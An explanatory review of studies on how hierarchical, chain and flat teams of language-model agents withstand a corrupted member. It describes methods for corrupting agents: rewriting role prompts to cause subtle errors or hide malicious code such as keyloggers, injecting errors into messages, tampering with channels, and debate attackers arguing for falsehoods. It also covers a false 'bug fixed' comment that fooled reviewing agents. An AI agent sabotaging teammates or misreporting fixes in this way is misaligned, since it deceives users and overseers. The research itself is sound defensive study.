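# How hierarchical, chain and flat teams of language-model agents withstand a corrupted member

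## What are hierarchical, chain and flat systems, and what is a corrupted member?

A language-model multi-agent system is a team of AI programs that split a task among themselves and exchange text until they have an answer. Developers use these teams to write software, browse the web, handle customer requests and check answers to hard questions. Any member can make mistakes, and some may carry harmful instructions. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that companies in different fields may each supply an agent to the same system, and that without central control some of those agents could be faulty. How much one bad member damages the final answer depends partly on which agents pass text to which others.

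### Agents, messages and graphs

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a large language model plus the software around it (tools, communication protocols and memory). A role prompt, a standing instruction placed before everything else the model reads, gives the agent its job ("you are the tester"). Several agents often run on the same model and differ only in this prompt. A message is text that one agent sends to another, and the result is the final output, which goes to the user.

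*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. Its definition of such a system requires at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared records, joint decisions or delegated actions. A program that samples one model ten times and keeps the most common answer does not meet this definition.

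Researchers usually draw the team as a directed graph. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, write it as G = (V, E). Each node in V is an agent, with its role prompt and its access to records and tools, and each edge (u, v) in E is a channel on which agent u sends messages to agent v. A two-way conversation therefore takes two edges. The pattern of edges, called the topology, determines which messages are possible but not which of them a particular task relies on.

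### Three arrangements

In a **hierarchical system**, workers report to one agent that combines what they send. For example, *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a general-purpose team from Microsoft Research, has an Orchestrator and four specialists: a web browser agent, a file reader, a coder and a terminal that runs the code. The Orchestrator writes a plan, picks a specialist, sends it an instruction and reads its report. If the work stalls too often, the Orchestrator revises the plan. At the end, it reviews the whole transcript and writes the answer. Li and colleagues class this design as a star, in which a hub has a channel to and from each leaf and the leaves have no channels between them, so five agents need eight channels. In LangChain's software library *LangGraph Supervisor*, workers can likewise communicate only with the supervisor, and supervisors can manage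 other supervisors.

The word "hierarchical" covers other graphs too. The hierarchy in *Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has three Analyzers that send their work to a Synthesizer, which sends nothing back. Huang and colleagues formally define a hierarchy as a tree with one root and no loops, but their shorthand for it, A → (B ↔ C), has two agents below the top that talk to each other, which a tree without loops does not allow. In all these designs, the other agents' work passes through one agent before it becomes the result.

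In a **chain**, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order. Every agent except the first and last has one incoming and one outgoing channel, so five agents need only four channels. MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) is a chain that imitates a software company. A Product Manager writes requirements, an Architect turns them into a design, a Project Manager distributes the work, an Engineer writes the code and a QA Engineer tests it.

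Real systems seldom follow a pure chain. MetaGPT keeps a shared pool of messages from which later roles can fetch earlier documents, so the Engineer can consult the original requirements instead of relying on the Project Manager's version. ChatDev, another simulated software company, runs design, coding and testing in order, but each step contains a dialogue between two agents and passes on only the resulting solution, not the conversation (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *ChatDev*). MetaGPT sends the user's request only to the first agent, while ChatDev broadcasts it to all of them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Shadows in the Code*. An agent that has the original request can check its neighbor's message against it.

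A **flat system** has no agent in charge. If every agent can send messages to every other, the graph is complete, also called a mesh, and n agents have n(n − 1) one-way channels, or twenty for five agents. The standard example is multi-agent debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model first answer a question alone. Each copy then receives all the other answers and updates its own, and this repeats for a set number of rounds. No agent picks the final answer, so the group has to converge or the designer has to add a rule such as a majority vote.

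These structures are also available outside research code. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), sequential, group-chat and manager-led orchestration are now stable in its Python and .NET libraries.

### One refund request, three routes

The customer-service task that Li and colleagues built has five roles: a customer-facing agent, a database agent, a policy agent, a transaction agent and a supervisor. Each has only the records or powers its job requires. In an invented example, a customer wants a refund for headphones she bought 40 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, or 60 for members, and she is not a member, so the team should refuse. Only the database agent can open her order, only the policy agent can read the rules, and only the transaction agent can release money.

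Under a hierarchy, the request goes to the supervisor, which asks the database agent and is told "40 days, not a member", then asks the policy agent for the two time limits. The supervisor combines the facts and refuses the refund. Neither worker learns what the other reported. If the database agent reports 20 days instead of 40, the supervisor applies the right rule to the wrong number of days and approves the refund, and nothing in the other messages it received contradicts that number.

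In a chain, messages might pass from the customer-facing agent to the database agent, the policy agent, the supervisor and finally the transaction agent. The policy agent receives the date, compares it with the limit and writes "outside the window, refuse". The supervisor may receive only that sentence. If the date was false, the supervisor is less able to catch the error than it was in the hierarchy, because it receives the conclusion without the date.

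In a flat team, the database agent and the policy agent each send their reports to all four colleagues at once. If the policy agent misapplies the 30-day limit, any of the others has the information to object. But only the database agent can open the order, so if it reports a false purchase date, all four colleagues can reason correctly from that date and still reach the wrong decision. If the customer mentioned the purchase date in her request, the team can notice that the two dates conflict.

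### Four ways to corrupt a member

A corrupted member is an agent whose output is wrong or harmful, whatever the cause. Experimenters use four main methods to corrupt an agent, and these methods are not interchangeable.

One way to corrupt an agent is to rewrite its role prompt, which Huang and colleagues automate with a tool they call AutoTransform. A language model reads the prompt, works out the agent's task, lists ways of getting that task subtly wrong, and writes a new prompt that keeps the task but tells the agent to make those errors. The experimenter cannot control how many errors result, because the agent may follow the new instructions inconsistently. Wang and colleagues also alter role prompts, but they tell the agent to hide malicious code, such as a keystroke logger, inside working software. They often do this to every agent in a phase of development, so "corrupted member" can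 mean several agents at once.

**Inserting errors into messages.** The agent keeps its normal prompt, and the experimenter corrupts the messages it sends. AutoInject, also from Huang and colleagues, selects each message with probability P_m and replaces a share P_e of its lines or sentences with faulty ones. The defaults are P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2, so a fifth of every message is wrong. This method gives exact control over the amount of error but is somewhat less realistic.

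**Swapping in a model without safety training.** Chen and colleagues keep one agent's role prompt but replace the model behind it with a variant that no longer tends to refuse harmful requests. This agent isn't told to sabotage anything and might handle the refund request well, but it behaves differently when somebody asks the team for something dangerous.

Li and colleagues tamper with a single channel between two agents. They intercept its messages and have a language model rewrite them into plausible falsehoods that serve a fixed goal, such as turning "deny" into "approve". The agents themselves all run normally.

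Tampering with a channel has much the same effect as corrupting its sender when the sender has only one outgoing channel, as in a chain or at the leaf of a star. The effects differ a good deal in a mesh of five, where each agent sends to four others. If someone tampers with the channel from the database agent to the policy agent, the other three agents still receive the true date, but a corrupted database agent can send a false date to all four. Single-channel experiments are therefore an easier test for dense networks than experiments that corrupt the whole agent.

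All four differ from an attack by a malicious user. Wang and colleagues call the two cases "malicious user, benign agents" and "benign user, malicious agents". A user who writes "ignore the 30-day limit" attacks from outside the team, through the channel every customer uses, and each agent still has its proper instructions and model. A corrupted database agent is inside the team, and the other agents treat its reports as facts. Yang and colleagues use a more detailed classification that separates outside content, users, members and shared infrastructure. They put the coordinator under infrastructure, but an orchestrator is also an agent that sends and receives messages, so a study of a corrupted orchestrator could go under infrastructure or members. Some experiments combine positions. Chen and colleagues, for example, send harmful requests to a team that already contains an unaligned member.

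### Two measures that do not convert

Performance drop is the clean system's score minus its score with a corrupted member. Huang and colleagues use it on tasks scored from 0 to 100. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the corruption produces a bad outcome, and the definition of that outcome varies by study. Li and colleagues define it as the attacked system getting a task wrong that the clean system got right.

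Suppose two teams each handle 100 refund requests. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity no wrong answer turns right under attack.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no corruption | 90 | 50 |
| Of those, wrong under attack | 18 | 15 |
| Correct under attack | 72 | 35 |
| Performance drop | 18 points | 15 points |
| Attack success rate (as in Li and colleagues) | 18/90 = 20% | 15/50 = 30% |

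Team B withstands the attack better when measured by performance drop, but Team A does better on attack success rate, because the two measures divide the results of the same runs by different denominators. Performance drop also lets wrong answers that the attack happens to turn right offset the losses. If the attack had corrected five of Team A's wrong answers, Team A's drop would shrink to 13 points and it would beat Team B on both measures, while its attack success rate would still be 20%.

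The other definitions of attack success differ even more. Chen and colleagues count harmful final answers to harmful prompts, so the rate can be above zero before anyone corrupts a member, because benign agents sometimes comply too. If one team answers 20 of 100 harmful prompts when clean and 50 with a corrupted member, while another goes from 45 to 55, the first has the lower attack success rate under corruption, even though its rate rose by 30 points and the second's by only 10. Wang and colleagues count generated programs that can carry out a malicious action, as judged mainly by another language model. A calculator that gives correct sums while recording the user's keystrokes counts as a complete success for that attack, but it need not lower the team's performance score.

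A rate of 40% in one study and 25% in another therefore cannot show which team is more resilient. Comparing arrangements within one study, with the same tasks and the same attack, is more reliable.

### Redundancy and partitioned information

Redundancy is the degree to which several agents independently do the same work or hold the same evidence. It is high among debaters who all receive the same exam question. Information is partitioned when each agent holds a fact that is needed for the decision and that no other agent has, as in the refund team.

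A majority vote withstands a corrupted agent better when the benign agents make independent mistakes and can check the evidence themselves. Suppose the five refund agents vote, and the one corrupted agent always votes wrong. Every agent can read both the order and the rules, and each of the four benign agents is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three of those four are, which happens about 95% of the time (0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1). If the four share a model and always make their mistakes together, the majority is right 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn about this case, where agreement overstates the evidence behind it. If only the database agent can open the order, and it is the corrupted one, benign agents that reason correctly from the false date vote the wrong way, and adding more of them does not help.

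A mesh sends every message to every agent, but it adds a second source for a fact only if a second agent can get at that fact. Agents in a hierarchy can duplicate each other's work or specialize. Three Analyzers that answer the same question for a Synthesizer are redundant, while the specialists under Magentic-One's Orchestrator mostly do different jobs. A study that compares a redundant hierarchy with a chain of specialists varies both topology and redundancy, so either could explain a better score for the hierarchy.

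## Which arrangement lost least in the first direct comparison?

Hierarchical systems lost least. In a study first posted in August 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems and measured how far the score fell on a scale of 0 to 100. The average drop was 5.5 points for hierarchical systems, 10.5 for flat systems and 23.7 for chains.

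All the agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, so the scores are only of historical interest. The ranking could still hold today if the arrangement itself caused the difference. It is hard to tell from this experiment whether it did, because the six systems differed in much more than which agents send messages to which.

### Six existing systems and four tasks

Huang and colleagues tested two published systems for each arrangement, rather than rearranging a single team three ways. In each system, they corrupted the agent that does the main work.

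| System | Class | Agents | Corrupted agent | Agent that gives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 5 | Code Engineer | Test Engineer |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI Assistant |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | One of two Debaters | Judge |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic |

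MetaGPT is the simulated software company described earlier. *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents Self-collaboration, in which an analyst plans a program, a coder writes it and a tester reports on it. Camel pairs a "User" agent that gives instructions with an "Assistant" agent that carries them out. SPP, short for Solo Performance Prompting, has a single model play several characters.

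MAD (Multi-Agent Debate) comes from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). Its debaters argue "tit for tat", and a judge manages the debate and settles on a solution. AgentVerse, from Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), recruits experts to suit the task. For mathematics and software, they prefer a layout in which one solver proposes an answer, the other agents review it, and the solver revises until the reviewers agree or the rounds run out.

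The four tasks were:

- writing 164 short Python programs (the HumanEval benchmark);
- answering 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps;
- translating 100 Chinese sentences that contain ambiguous words;
- judging which of two chatbots gave the better answer, for 80 pairs of answers that people had already labeled win, tie or lose.

In one translation example, a phrase that literally means "pull into water" must be translated as drawing someone into wrongdoing. BLEURT-20, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference, provided the translation scores. The other three tasks were scored by the percentage of correct answers. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task, because their design is tied to it. The other four systems did all four tasks, some of them with modified prompts.

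### How the errors got in

Huang and colleagues corrupted one agent at a time without warning the others. They ran every comparison with both AutoTransform (a rewritten role prompt) and AutoInject (errors put into messages). GPT-3.5 did the rewriting for both methods, even when the team ran on GPT-4o.

AutoTransform is designed to produce subtle errors, on the assumption that someone is checking the output. One trick that worked on all six systems was a false comment in the code. In the published example, a function that should detect a negative bank balance returns the wrong value. The reviewing agent notices the bug but approves the same line when it has a comment saying the bug has been corrected.

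By default, AutoInject inserts semantic errors into code, which let the program run but make it give a wrong result. It can instead insert syntactic errors, such as a missing colon, which stop the program from running. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 injected errors and found 23 wrong indexes or ranges, 20 miscalculations and 12 faulty logical operations. The rest included bad formatting and infinite loops. These are ordinary programming mistakes, so the results apply to careless agents as well as hostile ones.

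AutoInject also doesn't alter the message with the final result, to give the system a chance to recover. This detail appears in the first version of the paper, *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

### The order was the same for both models and both methods

The table gives the drop in points, averaged over the tasks that each pair of systems attempted.

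| Model and method | Chain | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Before any corruption, the three arrangements scored almost the same, between 53.0 and 55.6 with GPT-3.5 and between 67.2 and 67.8 with GPT-4o. Their ranking is therefore the same whether one measures the loss in points or as a percentage of the starting score.

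The chains' loss under AutoTransform more than doubled when the agents ran on GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues observe that faulty GPT-3.5 agents often lost track of their instructions as the conversation grew longer, and obeyed other agents who asked them to fix the mistakes. Faulty GPT-4o agents followed the harmful prompt more reliably. When a whole team runs on one model, a better model also makes the faulty agent more effective at sabotage, and in the chains the other agents' improvement did not make up for this.

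The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchy, which do not match the 5.5 in the abstract. The conclusion's figures come from the January 2025 version and are relative drops with GPT-3.5 only. The hierarchical score fell from 53.00 to 46.57 under AutoTransform (12.1%) and to 48.12 under AutoInject (9.2%). That version's abstract used the AutoInject figures for all three arrangements (9.2%, 26.0% and 31.2%). For the final version, Huang and colleagues changed the abstract to average point drops over both models and both methods, but left the old figures in the conclusion.

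The 2024 version gave a third set of figures: 23.6% for the hierarchical systems, 49.8% for the flat ones and 46.4% for the chains. These cover programming alone. The clean score for chains, 63.10, is exactly the average of MetaGPT's and Self-collaboration's programming scores. In programming, with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject, the flat systems did slightly worse than the chains, so second and third place already depended on which tasks were averaged.

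### Programming suffered most, and the averages do not weight it equally

The average drop was 22.6 points for programming, 9.9 for mathematics, 5.4 for text evaluation and 4.7 for translation. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drops to the exactness that programming and mathematics demand. A whole program can fail because of one wrong line, whereas a clumsy sentence makes a translation only somewhat worse.

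Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because a BLEURT point isn't equivalent to a percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy in text evaluation also had less room to fall, since random guessing among three labels is right a third of the time and the clean GPT-3.5 systems were right only about 45% of the time.

Because damage differs between tasks, the mix of tasks in each average also affects the comparison of arrangements. The chain average combines four scores from MetaGPT with one from Self-collaboration, and two of the five are for programming. The flat average has the same mix. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, so two of their eight scores are for programming. Programming, the task with the most damage, therefore counts for 40% of the chain and flat averages but 25% of the hierarchical average.

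For AutoInject, the published programming scores are detailed enough to correct this. The corrected rows below give each task a quarter of the weight.

| Drop under AutoInject | Chain | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, as published | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5, tasks weighted equally | 14.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, as published | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o, tasks weighted equally | 17.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

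The ranking stays the same, but with GPT-4o the hierarchies' lead over the flat systems shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.4. The hierarchies have hardly any lead outside programming. On the other three tasks, Camel lost an average of 2.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 2.1 with GPT-4o, while the two hierarchical systems lost 1.2 and 2.9. One arithmetic question is worth two points, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

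### How often the agent errs, and how badly

Huang and colleagues then varied the amount of error, testing only programming tasks, with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject. In the runs below, each faulty message had errors in 20% of its lines, and the share of the agent's messages that were faulty rose from 20% to 100%. The figures are drops in points, averaged over the two systems in each class.

| Share of messages with errors | Chain | Flat | Hierarchical |
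|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 11.0 | 18.0 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 19.5 | 21.0 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 29.3 | 31.7 | 15.9 |

The hierarchical systems lost least at every rate. But when only one message in five was faulty, the chains lost about as little, and MetaGPT solved four more problems than it had without errors. The main experiment used the 100% setting, where the arrangements also differ most in points. An agent that is wrong in every message is a reasonable model of sabotage, but a less reasonable model of an agent that makes occasional mistakes.

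Putting more errors into each message had a less regular effect. With one message in five faulty, the average score of the six systems fell from 60.6 to 53.1 when the share of bad lines rose from 20% to 40%, but was 53.8 at 60%. Huang and colleagues suggest that other agents notice when a message is full of errors and ask for a correction.

They conclude that frequent faulty messages do more harm than many errors in one message, which is true when most of the agent's messages are clean. But when every message was faulty, the score kept falling as the share of bad lines rose, from 39.2 to 29.9 to 22.8. Asking for a correction probably helps much less if the corrected message contains new errors. At the worst setting, MetaGPT's score fell from 50.0 to 6.7, while MAD's fell from 62.2 to 47.4.

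Semantic errors reduced performance by 25.6 points on average, compared with 17.0 for syntactic errors. Huang and colleagues think that broken syntax stands out because models were trained on so much working code, whereas recognizing that a loop should start at 1 instead of 0 requires understanding the task.

The systems varied widely around this average, though. Self-collaboration lost less than a point to syntactic errors and 35 to semantic errors, while SPP and AgentVerse lost about six points more to syntactic errors than to semantic ones.

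Huang and colleagues attribute Self-collaboration's result to a compiler, which would reject broken syntax automatically. But Dong and colleagues describe a tester that is a language model and only simulates testing, and they deliberately left the compiler out. Either Huang and colleagues ran a modified version, or the model caught the broken syntax by reading it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the result, because a team could add a compiler under any arrangement.

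### Errors that improved the result

Sometimes a team did better with the injected errors than without them. Huang and colleagues list ten such cases among 36 combinations of system, task and model under AutoInject, and one case under AutoTransform. All involve Camel, MAD or AgentVerse. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on text evaluation. In the separate test of error types, MAD's programming score rose from 62.2 to 67.1 when one debater's code had syntactic errors.

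They offer two explanations. One is double checking, which they illustrate with a Camel conversation about a Fibonacci function. The Assistant's code already gave the wrong value for the first number, and nobody had noticed. AutoInject then put an error in the line for the second number. The User agent pointed out the new bug, and the Assistant fixed both when it rewrote the function.

The other explanation is that debaters sharing a model can end up repeating the same arguments to each other, and a large error may turn the discussion in a new direction. If so, AutoTransform seldom helps because the agent makes up its own errors, which stay closer to what the model would have written anyway.

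Both explanations are plausible but weakly supported. Eight of the ten gains under AutoInject were in translation and text evaluation, and only one was in programming, where the double-checking example comes from. Camel may have repaired that one function, but its overall programming score fell by 33 points with the same model and the same kind of attack. The test sets are also small. In text evaluation, changing four of the 80 answers moves the score by five points.

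Longer conversations did not help either, since the agents spent more time on the hard problems and still got them wrong. Without injected errors, Camel's conversations averaged 9.3 rounds when they produced correct code and 9.8 when they failed. With injected errors, the averages were 8.9 and 11.6.

### Was it the hierarchy or the second answer?

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical result to an agent at the top that always sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same subtask. In their view, flat systems lack a leader to pick the best version, and chains lack both a leader and communication among the agents.

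In MAD, each debater writes its own code and defends it, so when one is corrupted, the judge still has a complete answer from the other. In MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, the corrupted agent was the only coder. A tester that finds a bug has to send the work back to the same agent, and in the main AutoInject experiment, every message from that agent except the final result got new errors.

Camel has the same weakness. Only its Assistant writes code, and when the User declares the task finished, the Assistant is instructed to copy out its last version word for word. The exception for the final message therefore helps little, because that message repeats code that already contains the errors.

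MAD therefore differs from the chains in two ways at once: it has a judge, and it has a second worker on the same task. AgentVerse helps to separate the two. It has reviewers and counts as hierarchical, but only one agent proposes solutions, and that was the agent Huang and colleagues corrupted. These are the programming scores with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject:

| System | Class | Clean score | With errors | Drop |
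|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |

AgentVerse lost the same number of points as MetaGPT, a chain, and nearly three times as many as MAD. We would expect this if having a second answer to choose from provided most of the protection, but it doesn't prove it, since AgentVerse and MAD also differ in their prompts and number of agents. Reviewers may well have helped somewhat even without a second answer, because AgentVerse started from a higher score than MetaGPT and so lost a smaller share of it (32% against 46%), and it lost less than the other three systems.

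The labels are also a problem. Huang and colleagues define a chain by one-way communication, but in Self-collaboration the tester sends its report back to the coder, and all the roles share a common record. MetaGPT's engineer also gets feedback, because in Hong and colleagues' design it runs tests on the code and can retry up to three times. The explanation that chains do badly because work passes only one way therefore doesn't fit either system as its designers describe it.

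The flat class fits its label even less well. Camel has only two agents, so its complete network is a single two-way conversation. Those agents are also unequal, since the prompts have the User always give instructions and the Assistant never do so. This is closer to a manager with one employee. SPP has one model playing all the parts, so it may not meet the definition by Yang and colleagues, which requires separately addressable participants. Neither system resembles a group of peers who each answer a question and then compare answers, so the 10.5-point drop is weak evidence about flat teams of that kind.

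Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They ran each system with its designers' own code and roles, which they say "inevitably entangles structural effects with prompt engineering". They hoped that using two systems per arrangement would average out some of the differences, but two is a small number for that, especially when the two differ as much as MAD and AgentVerse do.

The main comparison also covers only corrupted workers. The judge in MAD and the critic in AgentVerse were never corrupted, so the 5.5-point figure applies to a hierarchy with a reliable agent at the top. In a smaller test on Camel and MetaGPT, corrupting the agent that assigns the work did more damage than corrupting the one that does it.

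MAD's judge also had the advantage that all the agents in a team ran on the same model in this experiment. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* warns that a language model may not judge fairly when the debaters run on different models. That problem could arise at a company that buys its agents from several suppliers, which is the situation Huang and colleagues have in mind.

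The ranking is good evidence about these six systems with one bad worker, but much weaker evidence that hierarchies are generally safer than chains or groups of equals. A test of the general claim would change only the communication channels and keep the model, roles and number of coders fixed. Another test could add a second, independent coder to Self-collaboration and let the tester choose between the two programs. If most of the damage then disappeared, redundancy would be a better explanation than the arrangement.

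Huang and colleagues recommend that developers build hierarchical systems. Their programming results support the narrower recommendation that two agents solve the problem separately and a third, uncorrupted agent choose between their answers.

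## Do later experiments give the same ranking?

No later comparison reproduces the ranking by Huang and colleagues, who found hierarchical systems most resilient, flat systems second and chains least. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a chain was harmed least when one agent spread misinformation. Li and colleagues, who tampered with messages instead, measured the most damage in a chain. When Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) corrupted one specialist in a team in *TAMAS*, the team did about equally badly with and without an orchestrator.

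Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments corrupt different things, give the agents different information and count different outcomes as damage. They also use "chain" and "star" for different graphs.

### Among debaters, the chain lost least

The main weakness of the first comparison was that each arrangement had its own prompts and roles. Yu and colleagues avoided this by giving the same question to six copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and changing only which agents could exchange answers. The agents formed a chain, ring, binary tree, star or complete network, and every link worked in both directions. Each agent first answered alone, then spent nine more turns reading its neighbors' latest answers and reasons and updating its own.

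One of the six agents had instructions to defend a wrong answer as its own opinion and to explain why anyone who disagreed was mistaken. In a published transcript from a run with two such attackers, for example, the agents have to decide whether the first law of thermodynamics states that energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker argues that the statement is false because it leaves out that energy can change form. One honest agent answers correctly at first but accepts the argument by the fourth turn.

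The questions were 153 true-or-false facts, 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions and 113 arithmetic word problems. The score was the honest agents' average accuracy in the last turn. The last three columns below give the drop in points from runs in which all six agents were honest.

| Arrangement | Two-way links | Attacker's neighbors | Facts | Commonsense | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
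| Chain | 5 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Binary tree | 5 | 2 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Star | 10 | 5 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Complete network | 15 | 5 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a 29.7% loss for the star. This differs from the 26.1 points here because it is the relative fall on the factual questions from the first turn (95.0) to the last (66.8).

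Yu and colleagues' results with one attacker do not support, as a general rule, their conclusion that more densely connected networks are more vulnerable to misinformation. The complete network has three times as many links as the tree, yet it lost less on facts and arithmetic and about the same on commonsense. Yu and colleagues also checked whether a standard measure of how short the routes between agents are could predict the ranking. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that networks with shorter routes always did better, and −1 that they always did worse. The correlations were −0.2 for facts, −0.4 for commonsense and +0.8 for arithmetic, which average almost zero.

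An extra link can expose an honest agent to the attacker or bring it another honest answer. In the complete network, every honest agent receives the attacker's argument directly, along with four honest answers.

The star in this experiment is probably a hub whose five outer agents also form a ring. That graph scores exactly 0.833 on the route measure, the published value, whereas a plain star of six agents would score 0.667. It also fits the published figure for the hub's centrality and accounts for the ten links, rather than five, listed in the table. Each outer agent would then receive two honest answers alongside the attacker's, compared with four in the complete network, which may explain why the star lost twice as much.

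Yu and colleagues also placed the attacker differently in each structure, at one end of the chain, at the root of the tree and at the hub of the star. To check whether this mattered, they moved it to second place in the chain and to the edge of the star, and tested both teams on the commonsense questions. Both scores changed by only about two points, so the chain still scored well above the star.

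The claim about density is better supported when there are two attackers. On facts, the complete network's score fell to 58.5, close to the star's 57.0, while the chain still scored 81.4. The numbering in the published transcripts suggests that the two attackers were next to each other. If so, only one honest agent in the chain was directly linked to an attacker.

For arithmetic, there is hardly any ranking. With one attacker, the five drops in accuracy are within 1.5 points of each other. Yu and colleagues report variances of around 0.001 between runs, which is a standard deviation of about three points if they measured accuracy from 0 to 1. An agent can check a calculation by redoing it, but it can only check a claimed fact against what it remembers.

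The choice of model affected the amount of damage much more than it affected the ranking. With Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, honest agents' accuracy on facts fell from between 76% and 79% in the first turn to 28.6% in the chain, 18.9% in the complete network and 9.4% in the star. Guessing would give about 50%, so one attacker had persuaded most of the honest agents of most of its falsehoods. The chain was again best and the star worst, though the ring dropped from third place to fourth.

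Attackers who defended stereotypes had almost no effect. With one attacker, honest GPT-4o-mini agents classified at least 99.8% of the statements correctly in the last turn in every network.

None of the five networks had an agent that collected the answers and chose one. Even the root of the tree was an ordinary debater with two neighbors. The experiment therefore tests how far a falsehood spreads among agents with equal authority, and the tree's poor result is not evidence against a hierarchy with a judge. An average accuracy of 67% also doesn't determine how a vote would have gone. If the honest agents had made their mistakes on different questions, a majority could still have been right nearly every time.

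### In a customer-service team, the chain lost most

Li and colleagues measured the final decision of the whole team, not the average opinion of its members. They ran each task normally, then repeated it once for every channel, replacing that channel's messages with plausible falsehoods. They did this with five small and mid-sized models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. There were eight topologies, two of them random networks. The six designed ones were:

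| Topology | Agents | One-way channels |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 4 |
| Ring | 5 | 5 |
| Hub (star) | 5 | 8 |
| Hierarchy | 6 | 10 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 14 |
| Mesh | 5 | 20 |

In customer service, the attack succeeded about 35% of the time in the chain, the highest rate among the six designed topologies, and 10% in the mesh, the lowest. These rates are averages over channels, tasks and models. The ring was also among the more vulnerable topologies and the hybrid among the less vulnerable, so the star and the hierarchy fell somewhere in between.

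The attack success rate excludes tasks that a team got wrong without any tampering. Averaged over the five models, the chain got 89% of the customer-service tasks right without tampering, the mesh 83% and the hierarchy 74%. The mesh still ranks first when these failures are counted. Applying the average attack rates to these scores leaves roughly 75% of decisions correct in the mesh and 58% in the chain.

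The suite has only 20 customer-service cases, all invented, and the averages combine models with very different results. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the customer-service team in LangGraph, tampering in the mesh almost never worked with Qwen-3.5-9B or the smaller Gemma model in either version of the software, so other models must account for most of the 10%.

The task made more difference than the topology. In the debate task, identical agents answered 75 arithmetic and commonsense questions, and even the most vulnerable topology had an average attack success rate of about 7%, lower than that of the safest topology in customer service. Debaters all have the question and can work out the answer again, but a customer-service supervisor usually has no second record to check a purchase date against.

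Agents in a programming team also share their main information, since each receives the full description of the function to write. Li and colleagues say this gives programming teams, like debaters, more chances to correct themselves than the customer-service team has.

Even within customer service, the ranking depends on which channels an attacker can reach. The 35% and 10% come from tampering with every channel in turn, including those that leave the supervisor. A separate test limited the attacker to channels that an outsider could plausibly influence, such as those carrying customer messages or database records. Attacks then succeeded 16.3% of the time in the star, 5% in the chain and 4% in the mesh, so the star was the weakest and the chain was no longer much worse than the mesh. This second ranking is more useful to a company that worries more about poisoned records than about a break-in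 to its internal messages.

### Corrupting a channel is not the same as corrupting an agent

The table shows, for teams of five, how much milder a test single-channel tampering is for a mesh than for a chain.

| | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in total | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Share affected by corrupting one channel | 25% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Channels leaving one corrupted agent | 1 (0 for the last agent) | 1 for a leaf, 4 for the hub | 4 |
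| Share affected by corrupting that agent | 25% (0% for the last agent) | 12.5% for a leaf, 50% for the hub | 20% |

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose an attacker takes over one agent in a mesh. If each of its four outgoing channels had an independent 10% chance of turning a right decision wrong, which is the mesh's average rate in customer service, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The chain's rate is 35%, so the mesh would lose almost all of its advantage.

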